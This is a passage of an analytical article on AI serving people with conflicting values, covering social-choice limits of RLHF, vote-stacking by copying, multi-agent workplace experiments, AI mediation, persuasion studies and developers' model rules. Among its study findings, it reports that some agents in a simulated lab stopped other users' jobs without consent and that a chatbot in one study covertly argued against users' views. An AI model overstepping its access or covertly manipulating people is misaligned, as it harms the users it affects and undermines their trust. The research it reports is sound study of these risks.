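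The cake bet has the same flaw in a milder form. Sharing the cake produces 40 in total, while the bet produces 30 whatever the colour. Critch and Russell's theorem is correct, but it gives a frightening answer for two confident enemies. An AI that refused to arrange the duel would have to overrule a belief that at least one of its masters sincerely held, which is hard to reconcile with intent alignment. It could first show each man the other's evidence, but Critch and Russell assume that this has already happened, so each side knows what the other believes and neither wants to change its mind. They also note that both sides must still be willing to honour the contract after the implicit bets have been settled, and Bob may not be once his weight has fallen to a tenth.

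### The voting rule inside model training

Developers already combine many people's values when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well. When annotators disagree, the reward model still gives each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that the standard method combines their judgements by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly chosen alternative. The result is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer.

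Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A wins 55% of its comparisons. B wins 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%, so the Borda count puts B first even though a majority ranks A first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda tends to reward broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. That may appeal to people worried about conflict, but Borda can also reward duplication. If C is only a clumsier paraphrase of B, then B won because its side's answer appeared twice, and without C, A wins by 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though somebody has to decide which answers count as close.

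Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs a case with three options in which the option with the highest total utility comes second on every question, and Borda picks a different one. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how large such losses can get. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 10, someone who values two answers at 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks the first about 73% of the time.

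If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. At β = 10, the average user might get only a fifth of what was possible. For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and it can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as is normally done. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit. It trains a model whose answers users would prefer to any rival's at least half the time, on average. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model gives each of the three answers some of the time. All these figures describe the worst populations that fit the assumptions, so they don't measure how much users of real chatbots lose.

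A mixture suits questions where different users can receive different answers. It is less helpful to Anna and Ben, whose extension will either be built or not.

A reward model can score one answer above another even when every voter prefers the second. Earlier work had shown this for simple linear models. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that some richer models, including small neural networks of a fixed size, can fail in the same way. In one of their constructions, the voters agree about only one pair of answers, and the trained model gets that pair wrong because it uses its limited flexibility to fit the many disputed pairs. For linear models, they could prevent this in an idealized setting by spreading the comparisons evenly, but the model may still go against a consistent majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards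 in Alignment* (2026) describes a linear rule that avoids both failures. It builds on Copeland's voting method, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

Unanimity is rare among large groups of people, and Hollender and Kraiczy's "voters" are principles such as helpfulness and honesty. For human conflict, the missing information about how strongly people hold their preferences matters more. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the Nash rule, which multiplies utilities, favours the first (2 × 2 = 4 against 3 × 1 = 3). A developer can't tell which answer is which from one comparison per person, because an indifferent public and a bitterly divided one can produce the same votes. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough, and collecting the second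 takes little extra effort. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical method for building goals other than total welfare into a model, though developers would still have to choose the goal. None of this gives the losing side a disagreement point, so nobody can reject the result and fall back on something better.

### Counting people who can copy themselves

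Voting and bargaining both require a list of who counts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. In a 2010 short story, Dai imagined a villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that a rival AI will do this in a week, giving every human equal weight. He can't build his own AI in time, so he scans his brain and makes a trillion copies of himself. He gives each copy a slightly different experience so that it counts as a separate person, and compresses them to fit on his computers. Everyone else combined then has less than 1% of the total weight.

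Some readers hoped that Dr. Evil would turn out to be kind after enough reflection, a hope Dai later questioned in his posts on morality. Others wanted to count only the people alive at some earlier date, but one commenter asked why that would be fair, since it rewards whichever groups had grown fastest before the cut-off. Someone else suggested counting every possible human, and Dai pointed out that whoever defined "human" could then choose the result. He said the story added to his suspicion that something was seriously wrong with the scheme's underlying principle of giving people what they want and weighting them all equally.

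Kosoy's bargain is vulnerable to the same trick if the copying happens before the AI's launch. When one person wants the victim punished, the Nash rule selects peace, which scores 0.64 against 0.2 for punishment. If that person makes eight copies, the rule selects punishment. Maximizing the smallest share still results in peace, because identical copies have identical shares. But if each copy also wants a private utopia, and the AI divides resources equally, a trillion copies would leave ten billion other people with about 1% of the universe between them.

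## What experiments, surveys and developers' rules show

AI agents already act for different people in shared workplaces, so researchers can test part of the argument. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with teams in which a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra), and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

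The table shows the results for the two Claude models in three of the settings, when the agents in a team could message one another. In the lab and the software release, the score is a share of the highest total value possible. In the clinic, it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | What the users compete for | Opus 5, own agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, own agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
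|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | An overnight computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | Time to test and merge code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request, such as to pay more than an even share so the others could pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

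Most of the failures had little to do with loyalty. In the lab, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often completed the purchase before the message arrived. Opus 5's clinic agents did better when they could not message each other and had only the shared patient notes.

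In the lab, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so measuring the group's total can reward an agent for acting at another user's expense.

Separate agents could also beat the coordinator. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to use information from other callers and to book before ending the call, and the Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95.3%. In the lab, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. But somebody with authority over all the agents had to supply the procedure, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own may have no such person.

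The users in these scenarios had different interests but not different values. A useful compromise was always possible, and the experimenters could score the result because they had decided what each job was worth. Nobody can score Anna and Ben's dispute that way without taking a side. Better models may also stop missing messages and sitting idle, which would close much of the gap. But they might not treat other people's agents more gently, and an agent that is better at serving Anna is probably better at defeating Ben. On how agents treat each other, Paliskara and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war.

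Trade is a more promising case, since both sides usually want a deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market where customers' agents dealt with competing businesses' agents. When search worked perfectly, the best models got customers close to the greatest possible benefit. They did much worse as the market grew, and they tended to accept the first offer, which gave businesses far more reason to answer quickly than to make a good offer.

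### AI as a mediator

An AI that serves everyone could also help people who disagree find a position they share. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public deliberation. Participants write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly the participants will endorse each draft. The participants then criticize the leading statement, and the system revises it.

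The trials took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a figure also given in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the AI's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their numbers alone would.

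Later work has been more cautious. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of how people react when they learn that a deliberation will use AI. The study found that some groups were much less willing to take part, though it did not test any AI's output. An AI mediator is of little use in a conflict if one side won't talk to it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites Volpe's objection that a system built to maximize agreement may undermine deliberation, since Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

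Participants also have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time but bring back the problem of separate agents and the question of whether each represents its person faithfully.

The participants in the 2023 trials gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, and nobody had to live under it. People may approve of a carefully worded paragraph about immigration and still vote against each other. A far more capable AI mediator would presumably also be far more persuasive. If a group agreed after using one, it would be hard to tell whether its members had understood one another or the AI had persuaded them all to accept the same view.

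### How well AI persuades

Dai's 2018 argument about manipulation assumes that AI will be much better than people at changing minds, and in text conversations it already is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

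Compared with that control, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

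The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up had almost nothing to do with how much of what they were told was inaccurate.

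This supports Dai's suspicion that ordinary judgement is a weak defence, but the effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. They also could not detect an effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

People in these experiments had also agreed to listen to an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly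 persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its user into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to a superhuman persuader, so the effects should be visible, and he finds no evidence of them. That lack of evidence is weaker support than it looks, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot. But the experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a plausible reason why there might be little to find. The covert chatbot could argue only when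 it had an opening, and most people don't spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot.

None of these experiments had rival AIs try to persuade the same person, which is the situation Dai described. The closest is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions persuaded people, and the one arguing against the conspiracy had no consistent advantage. Participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the persuasive effect, which is some evidence against the view that defence is hopeless, but no opposing AI replied to the corrections.

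The experiments also measured opinions about policies and facts, which people can change without changing what they ultimately care about. Nobody has shown that a short conversation can make a devout person secular or a nationalist cosmopolitan. It is also unclear how much more persuasive a stronger AI would be. If persuasion depends on the volume of text, human reading speed may limit the stronger AI's advantage. But it might instead get to know its target over years or work through the target's friends, and experiments with strangers in a chat window can't show how well that would work.

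### How far people's values differ

How much this matters depends on how far apart people's values already are. Kosoy was confident that her values were close enough to most people's for a reasonable compromise. A survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a forum post about people who hold an ideology with absolute certainty, gives some reason to doubt that everyone's values are that close.

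A survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia kept 1,084 of them after checks on the quality of their answers. One item was the statement that if hell does not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people" with extreme suffering forever. Because people often answer such questions carelessly, the survey counted only those who agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever. The share who met all three conditions was 11–14% in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

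Dai doubted a table in which a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of all people deserved eternal unbearable pain. He suspected that the results had got mixed up or that many people had answered at random. An author explained that the table included almost everyone, attentive or not. With inattentive respondents excluded, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the figure at 10% or more. Dai replied that such a large drop suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful than the American and British ones, so their remaining answers might still be noisier. He passed on an AI search tool's suggestion to estimate carelessness from response times.

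The authors had not recorded response times for individual questions, and they did not accept the assumptions behind other ways of modelling carelessness. Their main defence was that random answers would rarely meet all three conditions of their measure. Someone answering at random would agree with the statement about three times in seven and pick "Forever", the last of 11 options, one time in 11. Almost any position on the slider would satisfy the third condition. About 4% of people answering at random would therefore meet all three, well below the reported shares. The authors added that the result held when they removed all the attention checks.

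This deals fairly well with random clicking. It works less well for people who always choose the far end of a scale, or who treat every question as a chance to condemn evil people, a possibility the paper acknowledges. The comparison between countries is the weakest part. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the checks, the respondents were not representative of their countries, and the questions may have changed meaning in translation. The American and British figures are harder to dismiss, although nobody knows how many of those respondents would act on what they said.

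Powerful AI could make that last reservation less reassuring. Today, a person who wants somebody to suffer forever has no way to arrange it, and would have to face the details while trying. The paper suggests that with sufficiently powerful AI, acting on a preference may become as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The AI would ask what its user wants and then do it, so even an unconsidered answer would be dangerous. We can't tell from the survey how many of these people would change their minds if an AI first helped them think it over. But 19.2% of participants leaned towards disagreeing with statements such as that people should always consider evidence against their beliefs, so some might not want that help.

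*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also draws on psychological research into "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for anything else. Offers of compromise over such values can backfire, because the other side takes the offer as an insult or a betrayal. The post's example is sovereignty over the site in Jerusalem that holds both the Temple Mount and the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Fearon thought rivals could usually get around an indivisible issue with side payments, but this research suggests the payments may sometimes make things worse. David Althaus, who co-wrote the post, expects the problem to become more prominent if AI brings abundance. People would have less reason to argue about jobs and prices, so a larger share of their disagreements would be about what is ultimately worth having.

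### What developers tell their models to do

Whether an AI would help one person override another depends partly on the rules its developer trains it to follow. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models covers a situation much like Anna and Ben's. Claude works for the people who instruct it, but it should still care about the wellbeing of others. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Anna's AI could therefore find her precedents and draft her application but could not lie to Ben, who would still face a very capable opponent.

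The constitution goes further when someone seeks a great deal of power. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair and open and whether the power stays accountable. This resembles Patell and Guest's proposal for an AI that respects other countries' sovereignty, and it likewise makes the model less aligned with its user's intent. People on opposite sides of a conflict would also judge legitimacy differently, since most revolutionaries think the government is the illegitimate party.

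OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions override the user's. In the versions from late 2025, OpenAI also promised not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic life.

Both companies have consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on them, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec and changed some passages where the two differed. In each case the company decided what to do with the answers. A consultation can show where the public agrees,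 but when people disagree, someone still has to choose a rule for combining their votes.

Some evidence suggests that a developer's choices affect how its models behave. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, while other leading models with their standard safeguards promoted them when told to. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading them. The contrast between Opus 5 and the GPT and Qwen agents in the simulated lab also suggests that agents with the same task can treat other people's work very differently. But these studies tested today's models in situations their developers could roughly foresee. A much stronger AI might interpret the same rules in unexpected ways, and a user who dislikes one company's rules can look for a model without them.

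If models do follow the rules, the developers who write them gain another kind of power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply persuasive AI could tilt a public dispute by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models.
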